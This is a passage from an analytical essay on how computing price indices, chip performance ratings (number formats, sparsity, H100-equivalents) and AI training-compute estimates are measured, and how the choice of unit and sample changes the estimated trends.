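| Jan 2009–Nov 2010 | −13.3% | −15.9% | −10.7% |
| Nov 2010–Jul 2014 | −3.5% | | −4.2% |

On these figures the slowdown was real, and the official index roughly captured it. Flamm also points to memory chips, whose prices fell by 27–38% a year between 2005 and 2011 on Korean and Japanese official indices. Over the next five years, annual changes in the same indices ranged from a 14% fall to a 2% rise.

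Flamm attributes the conflicting result to omitted variables. Features such as extra cores affect a chip's price both by raising its SPEC score and by raising its production cost. A regression on SPEC scores alone assigns both effects to performance. Flamm illustrates this with a simulated market in which the price of a chip with fixed features falls by $10 between two periods, while average speed rises by 500 units and the average price by about $1,990. The regression on speed alone values each unit at $4.13, so it predicts a price rise of $2,065. The $75 shortfall then appears as a fall in the quality-adjusted price, 7.5 times the true fall.

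Evidence from real chips also suggests that the disagreement comes more from the choice of controls than from the restriction to early prices. Flamm cites Sawyer and So (2017), who reproduced the rapid decline after 2009 using early prices and SPEC scores. When they added technical characteristics, the decline became much smaller, and statistical tests rejected the model without those characteristics. Byrne and colleagues tried a similar combination and got erratic coefficients, as often happens when a regression includes both a summary score and the characteristics that determine it.

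Their coefficients give another reason for caution, because β rose from between 0.9 and 1.2 in the first three pairs of years to between 2.1 and 4.0 from 2003–04 onwards. By the formula for δ, if average prices stay the same and performance rises by 25%, the quality-adjusted price falls by 22% when β is 1.1 and by 44% when it is 2.6. SPEC performance grew more slowly after 2004 than before, so the steady decline in their index is due in good part to the higher β.

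Flamm also tested whether Intel's list prices hid growing discounts on older chips. He compared list and retail prices for 163 processors between 2000 and 2010 and found no change in their relationship after 2006. This is evidence against hidden discounts, but it is not conclusive. Large computer makers negotiated their own terms, and Byrne and colleagues cite a report that Intel paid Dell $4.3 billion in rebates over 2003–2007. The retail data also end in 2010, just as Intel's list prices became most rigid.

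Flamm's method also has a weakness, because it uses a separate dummy variable for each architecture. When an architecture first appears, all of its chips are in the second period. Its dummy absorbs any price advantage they have over older designs, so δ depends only on architectures on sale in both periods. The index therefore misses part of what a new generation contributes, for much the same reason as a matched-model index does. That may be why his hedonic index mostly stays close to the matched-model index he built from the same data.

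The two academic indices thus probably err in opposite directions, with the true rate of decline after 2004 somewhere between them.

### Performance per dollar

A simpler approach is to divide a chip's price by its benchmark score. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, did this for the same general-purpose chips, central processing units (CPUs), to extend a long series on the cost of computation by the economist William Nordhaus. They also included graphics processing units (GPUs), the main type of chip used for AI. Their results are base-10 logarithms multiplied by 100 but are labelled as percentages, so the table converts them into annual percentage changes. For example, the original figure for CPU costs in 2000–2005 looks like a fall of 19% a year but corresponds to a fall of 36%.

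| Change in the cost of computation a year | 2000–05 | 2005–15 | 2015–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs | −36% | −19% | −3% |
| GPUs (from 2006) | | −28% | −17% |
| Combined, GPU share growing 10% a year | −36% | −19% | −4% |
| Combined, GPU share growing 30% a year | −36% | −19% | −17% |

Coyle and Hampton conclude that the decline did not slow until the mid-2010s. Their CPU figures don't fit that conclusion well, because the rate of decline roughly halved after 2005, a statistically significant change on three of their four benchmarks. They also chose 2005 and 2015 as the break points in advance, so the slowdown cannot be dated precisely from their data.

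The CPU figure for 2015–2022 depends heavily on one of the four benchmarks it averages. On that benchmark, which times single tasks in floating-point arithmetic, costs rose by about 15% a year. The other three alone give a fall of nearly 9% a year. The combined CPU and GPU figure depends even more on how fast the GPU share of computing is assumed to grow. Coyle and Hampton had no data on how much computing each type of chip did, so they set the GPU share at 1% in 2006 and tried different growth rates. At 10% a year the share reaches 5% by the end of the series, and at 30% it reaches 50%. With the same price data, the result for 2015–2022 is then a fall of either 4% or 17% a year.

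The GPU row matters most to an AI forecaster. It shows a price decline that slowed but remained fast, and it ends in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar grew 49% a year over 2023–2025, which corresponds to a price fall of 33% a year. The two series cover different chips, so the difference between them is not good evidence that the decline accelerated.

### Prices, mark-ups and technology

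Even a perfect quality-adjusted index measures prices, which depend on profit margins as well as production costs. If production cost falls by 20% a year while a firm raises its price from two to three times its cost over four years, the price falls by only about 11% a year.

Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel (2006), in *Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress*, found that an aggregate index of chip prices fell by 22.5% a year from 1975 to 1994, about twice as fast from 1994 to 2001, and by about 28% a year from 2001 to 2004. They used the accounts of Intel and the memory maker Micron to split the price per transistor (a chip's basic switching element) into cost and mark-up. Changes in mark-ups accounted for a notable part of the swings in both microprocessor and memory prices.

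Cost per transistor fell more slowly after 2001, even though the industry was still introducing new generations of manufacturing technology as quickly as in the late 1990s. Aizcorbe and colleagues attribute this divergence to the scale of production and the mix of products. They warn against inferring the pace of technology from chip prices or costs, even over moderately long periods.

The warning applies to the years after 2010, when the official index was almost flat. According to Flamm, Intel was then trying to raise its profit margins and faced much weaker competition from AMD. Some of the slowdown he measured may therefore reflect higher mark-ups.

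Intel's published figures for cost per transistor probably contain a measurement artefact. In a chart Intel showed investors in 2012, the decline in cost slowed from about 30% a year between 2001 and 2007 to 18% a year between 2007 and 2012. Its 2015 chart showed declines of only 12–18% a year from 2001 to 2012, accelerating to 19% a year between 2012 and 2014. Flamm, who measured the values from the slides, thinks a change of definition is a likely reason for the discrepancy. Intel had apparently switched from the actual area of its chips to a theoretical area per transistor, which leaves out some of the space needed for wiring.

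### What a flat official index shows

A forecaster can conclude from a flattening matched-model index that sellers have stopped cutting the listed prices of existing products, but needs the launch prices and measured performance of new products to learn whether computing is still getting cheaper. For microprocessors, these show that the price of performance kept falling after 2009, and faster than the official figure of 6% a year. They also show that progress had slowed since the 1990s, when SPEC performance rose by about 60% a year. Byrne and colleagues dispute the slowdown in prices, but even in their figures performance rose by only 29% a year after 2004.

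The uncertainty is large compared with most trends in computing. From 2004 to 2013, the official index fell by 0.08 orders of magnitude a year, while Byrne and colleagues' preferred index fell by 0.25. Over ten years, the official rate would make a given amount of performance about 7 times cheaper, and Byrne and colleagues' rate would make it more than 300 times cheaper.

Few official series allow a closer check. The Bureau of Labor Statistics stopped publishing its microprocessor index in April 2015, apparently for confidentiality reasons. Coyle and Hampton quote a 2022 estimate by Byrne that about half of US investment in electronic equipment is measured using price indices whose quality adjustment has little or no research behind it. They also cite work by Fleming suggesting that official software indices understate price declines, partly because firms have switched to free software. The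 flatness of the official computer index since 2017 is therefore weak evidence on its own about the price of computing power.

The consequences for national output are smaller. Most chips are inputs to other products and do not count directly in GDP. Byrne and colleagues calculate that adopting their index would change US growth only slightly. An error in the price of finished computers matters more, because statisticians use that price to deflate business investment.

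## Changed units of computing performance

A forecaster who distrusts price indices can instead count how much work a machine does per second, but the unit of work has changed several times. Clerks added columns of figures, mainframes executed instructions, and AI chips multiply large matrices of low-precision numbers. Joining these counts into one series requires link factors that convert one unit to another, and these factors depend on the tasks that the analyst uses to compare the machines.

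### From manual arithmetic to microprocessors

The longest series of this kind is Nordhaus's, which Coyle and Hampton extended. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus 2007) gathers price and performance data on 253 devices from 1850 to 2006. It measures performance relative to manual calculation, with one unit of computer power equal to the speed of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds.

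To put machines on this scale, he relied partly on a formula by the computer scientist Hans Moravec:

power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length/2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8]

The numerator approximates the information in one operation, in bits. The denominator is the average time per operation, in seconds, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. For a clerk who works with five-digit numbers (about 16 bits) and holds one digit in memory (3.3 bits), the numerator is about 15.7 bits and the denominator 16.1 seconds, so the result is close to 1 bit per second.

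No single measure covers the whole period, so Nordhaus joined several.

| Approximate years | Measure |
|---|---|
| Up to 1944 | Time to add two numbers |
| 1944 to the 1980s | Instructions or operations per second |
| 1944–1972 | A formula by Kenneth Knight that includes input and output time |
| 1984–1990 | Dhrystone, a short test program |
| From 1993 | SPEC test suites |

Later ratings compare each computer with a reference machine, the VAX 11-780, which the industry treats as performing one million instructions per second (1 MIPS). On Nordhaus's scale, the VAX is about 150 million times as fast as a clerk. This ratio links MIPS ratings to manual arithmetic. Ideally, the links would weight each task by its economic importance, as a price index weights goods. Nordhaus had no data for such weights, and the SPEC tests include tasks that few households run, such as quantum physics.

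The join around 1944 did not create the break in the growth trend, although a statistical test puts the break in the same year. Addition time is available on both sides of the join, and between 1900 and 1978 it improved at almost the same rate as the full index. Before the Second World War, the best machines were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a clerk. Since 1945, performance per dollar has grown by an average of 57% a year. (Nordhaus gives this as 45%, because he states growth rates as differences in natural logarithms.)

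The apparent slowdown in performance growth in the 1980s is more doubtful. The median machine in Nordhaus's data was only twice as fast in that decade as in the 1970s, a growth rate of about 8% a year. But it had half as much memory, and its cost per calculation fell by 25% a year. Small personal computers had probably replaced larger machines in the sample.

Nordhaus also tested the whole chain against a direct measurement. A 1.7 GHz Dell computer took 315 seconds to do a trillion additions and 60 seconds to do 100 billion multiplications. From these times he calculated that it was 4.7 × 10¹¹ times as fast as a clerk, close to the 4.1 × 10¹¹ in the chained index. The agreement may be less close, because the formula as printed gives only about 1.6 × 10¹¹ for the same times, assuming 32-bit words and a typical memory for the period. Even so, an error by a factor of 2.6 over 156 years would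 change the growth rate by only 0.6% a year. The test covers only addition and multiplication, so it can't detect drift in how the benchmarks measure other tasks.

### From trillions to annual growth

Nordhaus's headline result is that computing improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard. His detailed results give a slightly narrower range:

| Standard | Gain, 1850–2006 | Growth a year |
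|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2.05 trillion | 20% |
| Calculations per dollar, constant prices | 7.1 trillion | 21% |
| Calculations per hour's wages | 73 trillion | 23% |

The headline totals differ by a factor of 45, but over 156 years that is a difference of 2.9 percentage points in annual growth. A 1.7 trillion-fold gain is 19.8% a year, since (1.7 × 10¹²)^(1/156) = 1.198, and a 76 trillion-fold gain is 22.7% a year. Over ten years, the lower rate gives a 6-fold gain and the higher rate an 8-fold gain.

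Much of the gap comes from rising wages rather than better computers. The wage-based total is ten times the dollar-based one because wages rose tenfold relative to prices, or about 1.5% a year. An hour's pay would have bought more calculations in 2006 than in 1850 even if their price had not changed.

Over short periods, the choice of benchmark can matter more than the choice of standard. Nordhaus compared two tests on the same 30 personal computers, sold over eleven months in 1998 and 1999. Performance per dollar rose by 46% a year on SYSmark98 and by 27% on WorldBench. Both estimates have large standard errors, and part of the gap may be chance. Over 1992–2002, his own index grew about ten logarithmic points a year faster than WorldBench, which compounds to a factor of 2.7. Over 1938–2006, his index outgrew computer clock speeds by a similar margin, which compounds to a factor of about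 900.

### Different units and a mislabelled axis

Different versions of Nordhaus's work also use different scales. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2002) defines one unit as the ability to add twenty 32-bit numbers in a second, which rates the VAX at 1 million units instead of 150 million. The change of unit doesn't affect growth within either version, but joining early values from the 2002 version to later values from the 2007 version would add a false increase of 2.2 orders of magnitude. If the join fell halfway through a fifty-year series, it would raise the fitted annual growth factor by 16%.

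AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), a comparison of sources by a group that researches the future of AI, found a larger problem in a chart in a 2001 version. The chart's vertical axis differs from other sources by about seven orders of magnitude and appears to be mislabelled. The slope is unaffected, but the level would mislead a forecaster predicting when some amount of computing will become affordable. At the chart's own long-run rate of a factor of ten every five years, the prediction would be off by about 35 years.

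AI Impacts compared Nordhaus's growth rates with estimates by Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) and by Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014), and with a list on Wikipedia. It also estimated recent trends for GPUs in a separate analysis of data up to 2017. All the estimates are for performance per dollar.

| Estimate | Unit | Period | Years per tenfold gain | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, 2001 version | Standard operations | 1940–2001 | 5 | 55% |
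| Muehlhauser and Rieber | MIPS | 1940–2014 | 5.2 | 56% |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber | MIPS | 2000–2014 | 4 | 77% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | MIPS | Since the 1940s | 5.6 | 51% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | FLOP/s | Since the 1940s | 7.7 | 35% |
| Wikipedia list | FLOP/s | 1961–2015 | 3.9 | 82% |
| AI Impacts, GPUs | Peak FP32 | About 2011–2017 | 10–16 | 15–26% |
| AI Impacts, GPUs | Passmark test score | To early 2017 | 12 | 21% |

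Sandberg and Bostrom's two estimates show the effect of the unit most clearly because both come from the same collection of data. Over sixty years, they would diverge by nearly three orders of magnitude. Sandberg and Bostrom also estimated that FLOP/s rise as MIPS to the power of 0.89. Under that relation, a tenfold improvement that takes 5.6 years in MIPS would take 6.3 years in FLOP/s. This explains less than half of the gap between the two estimates, and the rest probably comes from differences in the machines and years that each measure covers.

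The three long-run estimates of 5 to 5.6 years agree well, but Nordhaus drew on Moravec's data, as did Muehlhauser and Rieber, so the estimates are not independent. AI Impacts considers the Wikipedia list dubious. The list has only two entries before 1990 and switches to GPUs in later years.

The two GPU estimates seem to show a sharp slowdown after decades of faster growth. AI Impacts notes that the long-run trends use somewhat different measures, which might explain part of the difference. It also twice found that a benchmark's results had changed substantially over time, apparently because its publisher had updated the test without renaming it. Scores from different versions of another test, Geekbench, differed by a factor of five.

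### What a chip's rated speed counts

Series on AI chips mostly use peak speed, which manufacturers calculate from the design. A chip with 10,000 arithmetic circuits, each doing one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle at 1.5 billion cycles a second, has a peak of 30 trillion FLOP/s. It reaches that speed only if every circuit is busy in every cycle. Circuits often wait for data from memory or other chips, so the achieved speed is lower.

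AI Impacts assumed that the ratio of achieved to peak speed was roughly constant, and a constant ratio would not affect the trend. If the ratio instead fell from 50% to 35% over five years, growth in peak speed would overstate growth in achieved speed by about 7% a year.

The ratio can also move the other way. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The research firm SemiAnalysis explains that agents' long conversations strain a chip's memory, whereas short single requests mainly test the chip and its basic software. Two chips with the same peak performance can therefore run the same agent at different speeds.

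Peak speed also depends on the number format. A 32-bit number (FP32) carries about seven decimal digits. Formats with 16, 8 or 4 bits are less precise, but their circuits are smaller, so a chip can fit more of them. Peak speed usually doubles when the number of bits halves. Many chips also have matrix units, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Nvidia introduced its version, tensor cores, in 2017.

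Some chips can also exploit sparsity, the presence of many zeros in a grid of numbers, by skipping multiplications by zero, which add nothing to a sum. The manufacturer may count the skipped operations as if the chip had performed them. Nvidia's version requires two zeros in every group of four numbers and doubles the rated speed. A "dense" rating excludes the skipped operations.

The table below combines these two doublings with Epoch AI's 2024 estimate that moving from ordinary 32-bit circuits to 16-bit matrix units brought a tenfold gain.

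| Convention | Typical rated speed |
|---|---|
| FP32, ordinary circuits | 1 |
| 16-bit, matrix units, dense | 10 |
| 8-bit, matrix units, dense | 20 |
| 8-bit, matrix units, skipped operations counted | 40 |

A series that used the top row for its first chip and the bottom row for its last would gain 1.6 orders of magnitude from the change in convention alone. Over ten years, that adds 0.16 orders of magnitude a year, more than the 0.13 a year that chips gained at a fixed 16-bit format. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman reports that growth at 32 bits was similar and treats the gains from new formats and tensor cores as additional.

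Published figures for a single chip can vary nearly as much as successive generations do. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) lists 16-bit ratings of 280 to 400 trillion operations a second for variants of Huawei's Ascend 910B, with 320 trillion the most common. The chip's 8-bit ratings are twice as high, at 560 to 800 trillion. The highest 8-bit rating is 2.9 times the lowest 16-bit rating, a difference equal to more than three years of progress at 36% a year.

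For Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, their data imply a dense 8-bit peak of 1,979 trillion operations a second. By the rules above, its peak is about 990 trillion with 16-bit numbers and nearly 4,000 trillion with 8-bit numbers and sparsity. A press report could reasonably call any of these figures "the speed of the H100", but a series has to use the same number format and sparsity assumption throughout.

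### Doubling times in a 2022 study of GPUs

In 2022, Epoch AI estimated trends for 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and compared its estimates with other claims. The figures are now historical, but they show how much of the disagreement comes from differences in units and samples.

| Estimate | Doubling time (years) | Growth a year | Unit | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All GPUs | 2.46 | 33% | Peak FP32 per dollar | 470 models, 2006–2021 |
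| GPUs used in machine learning | 2.07 | 40% | Peak FP32 per dollar | 26 of the 470 |
| Best-value GPUs | 2.95 | 26% | Peak FP32 per dollar | 57 of the 470, the best in each month |
| GPUs with 16-bit ratings | 2.30 | 35% | Peak FP16 per dollar | 91 of the 470 |
| Huang's law | 1.08 | 90% | Peak FLOP/s per chip | None; a claim of 25-fold gains every 5 years |
| Bergal (2019) | 4.4 | 17% | Peak FP32 per dollar | GPUs available by 2019 |

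Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive, describes growth in chip speed without dividing by price. Speed and speed per dollar can grow at very different rates because chips have become more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300, sold from 2025, is about 200 times as fast as the P100 of 2016 but costs 5.5 times as much in constant dollars. Over roughly nine years, that is a doubling time of 1.2 years for speed and 1.7 years for speed per dollar. Huang's rate is therefore roughly right for the growth in speed between these two chips, but not for the growth in speed per dollar.

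Bergal's estimated doubling time falls from 4.4 years for FP32 to 3.0 years for ordinary FP16 and 1.8 years for FP16 operations that combine a multiplication and an addition. Epoch AI found no significant difference between FP32 and FP16 and attributes Bergal's 1.8 years to a sample of only nine data points. Its own evidence on this point isn't strong, because the 95% confidence interval for FP16 runs from 1.69 to 3.62 years.

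A switch to matrix units during the period could produce a gap of this size. Suppose chips improve by 0.122 orders of magnitude a year over fifteen years, and the switch adds a tenfold gain three-quarters of the way through. The formula for a step gives a bias of 6 × 1 × 0.75 × 0.25/15, or 0.075 orders of magnitude a year, which shortens the estimated doubling time from 2.5 years to 1.5.

The choice of data also affects the trend. Epoch AI suspects that GPUs used in machine learning improved faster partly because laboratories spent more on the best models over time, so it considers a doubling time of about 2.5 years the most reliable estimate for the hardware itself. It discarded data from before 2006 because most data sheets then listed no FLOP/s figures. It also dropped the 16-bit ratings of 20 GPUs because they were about 60 times lower than the 32-bit ratings and might be errors. Some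 may have been correct, since AI Impacts found GPUs that ran up to 32 times slower in a format they were not designed for.

### The current estimate

On 5 November 2026, Epoch AI's dashboard still estimated that performance per dollar had grown by 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. Almost every part of the measurement has changed since the 2022 study, which estimated 33% a year, so the higher figure doesn't by itself show a large acceleration.

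| | 2022 study | Current estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Growth a year | 33% | 49% (90% interval: 36–66%) |
| Period | 2006–2021 | 2023–2025 |
| Speed | Peak FP32 | Peak operations × bits per number |
| Chips | 470 GPUs, each counted once | 24 AI chips, weighted by spending |

The current series divides the combined performance of all chips sold in a quarter by the money spent on them, so it can rise when buyers switch to better-value chips, even if no chip improves. Performance per dollar grew by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. From the first quarter of the series to the last, it rose 2.5-fold, or about 40% a year. The fitted line is steeper, at 49% a year, because least squares uses every quarter, not only the first and last.

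Multiplying operations by bits removes most of the effect of the number format. A chip that does twice as many operations with numbers half as long gets the same score. The adjustment is incomplete when a manufacturer speeds up one format disproportionately. For example, a chip that runs three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8 scores 50% higher at 4 bits, but only users who can work with 4 bits benefit.

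The GB300 may be such a case. Epoch AI's figures for performance per dollar, combined with the price ranges documented by You and colleagues, imply that it scores about 1.5 times as high as its predecessor, the GB200. If the whole advantage is in 4-bit arithmetic, a buyer who needs 8-bit arithmetic got about 19% less performance per dollar at the end of 2025 than the series shows.

Prices are not fully comparable either. Epoch AI uses the market price for Nvidia's chips, but for Google's and Amazon's own chips it uses what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, which makes these chips look cheaper. Google has begun to sell its chips to other firms, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of chip shipments, will account for the prices those customers pay. The average price of a Google chip could then rise without any change in the chip or in what Google itself pays.

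Epoch AI has also changed its price basis. An earlier analysis divided the price of an eight-GPU server by eight and deflated it with a producer price index for the data industry. The current series covers the chip or module alone and uses consumer prices. When Epoch AI introduced its hardware database, it reported that leading AI chips were becoming 30% more cost-effective a year. Some of the rise from 30% to the current 49% may be real, but the published figures don't show how much of it comes from the new method.

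### Holding the format at FP32

Our World in Data measures every GPU at its peak FP32 speed and gives consistency across different hardware as the reason. Nearly all chips, old and new, have an FP32 rating, so the series can run for many years without a change of number format.

However, the series leaves out the faster formats in which most AI training now takes place. Our World in Data explains that it also excludes electricity, cooling and better software, and notes that real performance may be higher than the chart shows. That note concerns the level of performance, but the chart may also understate its growth. If designers devote more of each chip to matrix units and less to ordinary FP32 circuits, growth in a fixed-format series will slow even while AI users get faster chips.

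Using a constant unit prevents false jumps in a series, but the series can still become irrelevant. This happened with performance on 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations often need. AI Impacts found that 64-bit performance per dollar did not improve for five years and then fell markedly. It concluded that manufacturers were trading 64-bit speed for 32-bit speed, and it disregarded the 64-bit series as a guide to the overall trend.

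### H100-equivalents

Many estimates of total AI computing capacity now use a unit based on one chip, the H100. In Epoch AI's database, a chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak dense 8-bit speed divided by that of the H100. A million Google TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

The value depends on the conversion rule, although the unit's name suggests a fixed physical quantity. Epoch AI chose 8-bit speed because it understands that major laboratories now widely use 8-bit formats for both training and inference. If they moved to 4-bit formats, the same reasoning would support using 4-bit speed. The next table applies four possible rules to two hypothetical chips. The older chip performs 500 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and has no faster format. The newer one performs 2,500 trillion at 16 bits, 5,000 trillion at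 8 bits and 15,000 trillion at 4 bits.

| Conversion rule | Older chip | Newer chip | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 0.51 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 8-bit speed, or 16-bit if no faster | 0.25 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Operations × bits, best format | 0.51 | 3.8 | 7.5 |
| Fastest format on each chip | 0.25 | 7.6 | 30 |

Epoch AI says that in most cases the choice of rule doesn't matter, because speed usually doubles when the number of bits halves. That holds as long as each chip supports the same formats and gains equally from them. The table shows differences because the older chip gains nothing from 8-bit numbers and the newer one gains more than usual from 4-bit numbers.

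The estimate for Huawei's chips depends heavily on one assumption. No 8-bit rating has been published for the Ascend 910C, so You and colleagues assumed one about twice the 16-bit rating. They estimate Huawei's 2025 total at 530,000 H100-equivalents, of which 460,000 come from this chip. If the 910C were no faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit numbers, its contribution would be half as large.

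*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) measures performance in 16-bit FLOP/s. Switching that series to 8-bit figures without a link factor would add a false increase of 0.3 orders of magnitude for a cluster of H100s.

The unit can also change when a series counts chips instead of operations. In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive compared sales of 4 million GPUs from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, with sales of 6 million Blackwell GPUs. Each Blackwell package contains two pieces of silicon, and he counted each piece as a GPU. Under the earlier definition, Nvidia had sold 3 million Blackwell GPUs, so the apparent 50% increase becomes a 25% decrease. Chip counts also miss improvements in the chips. Epoch AI estimates that shipments of Google's chips rose by about 65% in number and doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026.

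### Lower precision as artefact and as progress

The dispute over whether growth from shorter number formats is real predates AI chips. Nordhaus criticised MIPS in 2002 because it ignores the length of the numbers and the difficulty of the instruction. He compared using MIPS to judging an engine by its revolutions per minute instead of its speed and fuel economy. *The case for fine grained tracking of compute for AI* makes a similar objection to FLOP/s, arguing in verse that an operation on 2-bit numbers is not equivalent to one on 64-bit numbers and that performance should be measured in bits of information per second.

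The opposing view is that users care about results rather than numerical precision. In 2018, a reader of AI Impacts' analysis, who believed that Google had rated a chip's speed using a short number format, defended the practice on the grounds that the format works for machine learning. He later realised that he had confused two generations of the chip, but his argument does not depend on which chip was involved.

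Both sides can be right, because the gain depends on the workload. Suppose a new chip is as fast as the old one at 16 bits and twice as fast at 8 bits. If a share u of a job's operations can use 8-bit numbers without harming the result, and arithmetic speed is the only limit, the job runs 1/(1 − u/2) times as fast as on the old chip.

| Share of operations that can use 8 bits | Actual gain in speed | Overstatement if the rating doubles |
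|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 1.10 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The doubled rating is entirely an artefact for a simulation that needs 64-bit numbers throughout, but entirely progress for a language model that gives equally good answers at 8 bits. A model that needs 10% more 8-bit operations to reach the same quality gains a factor of 2/1.1, or 1.82. Adjusting for bits, as Epoch AI does in its performance-per-dollar series, removes the gain from the shorter format for all of these users, so it understates progress for the language model.

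An analyst needs to know when developers began using a number format for a workload, as well as when chips first supported it. If a chip gained an 8-bit mode in one year and developers learned to train with it three years later, a series based on peak ratings would show the performance gain three years too early.

Even real gains from shorter formats are a poor basis for extrapolation. Speed usually doubles each time the number of bits is halved, so the three halvings from 32 bits to 4 multiply it by eight. Only two more halvings are possible before reaching 1 bit, so shorter formats can add at most another factor of four. A forecaster should first estimate growth at a fixed format, then add format changes as separate steps, each with its own date and limit.

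## Definitions, samples and revised estimates in training-compute series

A training-compute series records the total number of operations used to train each model, whereas a chip rating describes how fast hardware can perform operations. Developers often don't publish that total, so many of the points are estimates. Compilers of the series also decide which models to include and which operations count as training, and any of these choices can change the slope.

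### Estimating a single training run

Training compute is a quantity, measured in FLOP, while FLOP/s is a speed. A petaflop/s-day is also a quantity, equal to the work a machine does in one day at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* rounds this to 10²⁰, so a series that mixes exact and rounded conversions contains errors of up to 16%.

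Analysts estimate a run's compute either from the model's operations or from the hardware:

compute = operations per forward pass × 3 × examples × epochs

compute = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × training time × utilisation

In a forward pass, the model processes one example. The backward pass then calculates how to adjust the model and takes about twice as many operations, which is why the first formula multiplies by three. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve.

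Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez applied both methods in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), an analysis better known as "AI and Compute". One of their examples is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. A forward pass takes 0.75 billion multiply-adds, each consisting of one multiplication and one addition. AlexNet's developers trained it on 1.2 million images for 90 epochs, so the first method gives

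0.75 × 10⁹ × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 = 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

The training took five to six days on two graphics cards with a peak of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s each. Assuming 33% utilisation, the second method gives

2 × 1.58 × 10¹² × 5.5 × 86,400 × 0.33 = 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

The estimates from operations and from hardware both come to a little under 0.006 petaflop/s-days, but the two methods don't always agree so well. For Neural Architecture Search, a Google project that trained 12,800 small networks, Amodei and Hernandez got 22 petaflop/s-days from operations and 31 from hardware.

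The factor of 2 in the first calculation is a convention. Chip makers usually count a multiply-add as two operations, but some software that counts a model's operations treats it as one, which would give AlexNet 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Switching from one operation to two halfway through a series adds a false step of 0.30 orders of magnitude. The step formula then gives a doubling time of 5.6 months for a twelve-year series whose true doubling time is 6.0 months, and 4.4 months for a two-year series with the same true doubling time.

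Changes in utilisation can make a compute series drift gradually. Epoch AI cites reported rates of 25% for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and 56.5% for LaMDA, a Google model announced a year later. An analyst who assumed 33% for both would understate the growth in compute between them by a factor of 2.3. Epoch AI therefore prefers to count operations when enough details are available, according to *Estimation*, the methods page of its model database. The database counts each operation equally whatever its number format, but an analyst using the hardware method still needs to know the format because the chip's peak speed depends on it.

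Training-compute estimates vary even for well-documented models. Epoch AI's *Records* uses the example of Meta's Llama 2 70B, which has 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. For language models, the first formula becomes 6 × parameters × tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The hardware method gives 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, assuming 40% utilisation.

Epoch AI labels a record "confident" if it expects, with 90% probability, that the true value lies within a factor of 3 of its estimate, "likely" if within a factor of 10, and "speculative" if within a factor of 31. Independent errors of this size mostly average out in a trend, but errors from shared conventions and assumptions do not.

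### Three samples and their growth rates

Amodei and Hernandez found that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. They fitted this trend to only 15 systems, which they chose because the results were well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough information for an estimate. An appendix lists important results that they left out of the trend because they used modest amounts of compute, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Training the transformer took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, nearly 20,000 times less than the figure implied for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of the same year.

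Later analysts got very different growth rates. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2021 analysis by Lyzhov, who added seven newer models to the OpenAI data. The largest run of 2020, GPT-3, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017, and Lyzhov put the doubling time for 2018–2020 at more than two years. Sevilla and colleagues compiled their own dataset of 123 systems and divided the recent ones into "regular-scale" and "large-scale" groups.

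| Study | Sample | Period | Doubling time | Years to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Hernandez | 15 compute-heavy systems | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 2.8 |
| Sevilla and colleagues, regular-scale | 72 systems | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.7 |
| Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale | 16 systems | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 8.2 |
| Lyzhov | OpenAI's data plus 7 newer systems | 2018–2020 | Over 2 years | About 20 or more |

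The last column multiplies each doubling time by 9.97, the number of doublings in a thousandfold increase. A forecaster who expects some capability to need a thousand times today's compute would predict its arrival in anywhere from under three years to about twenty, depending on which study's doubling time they used.

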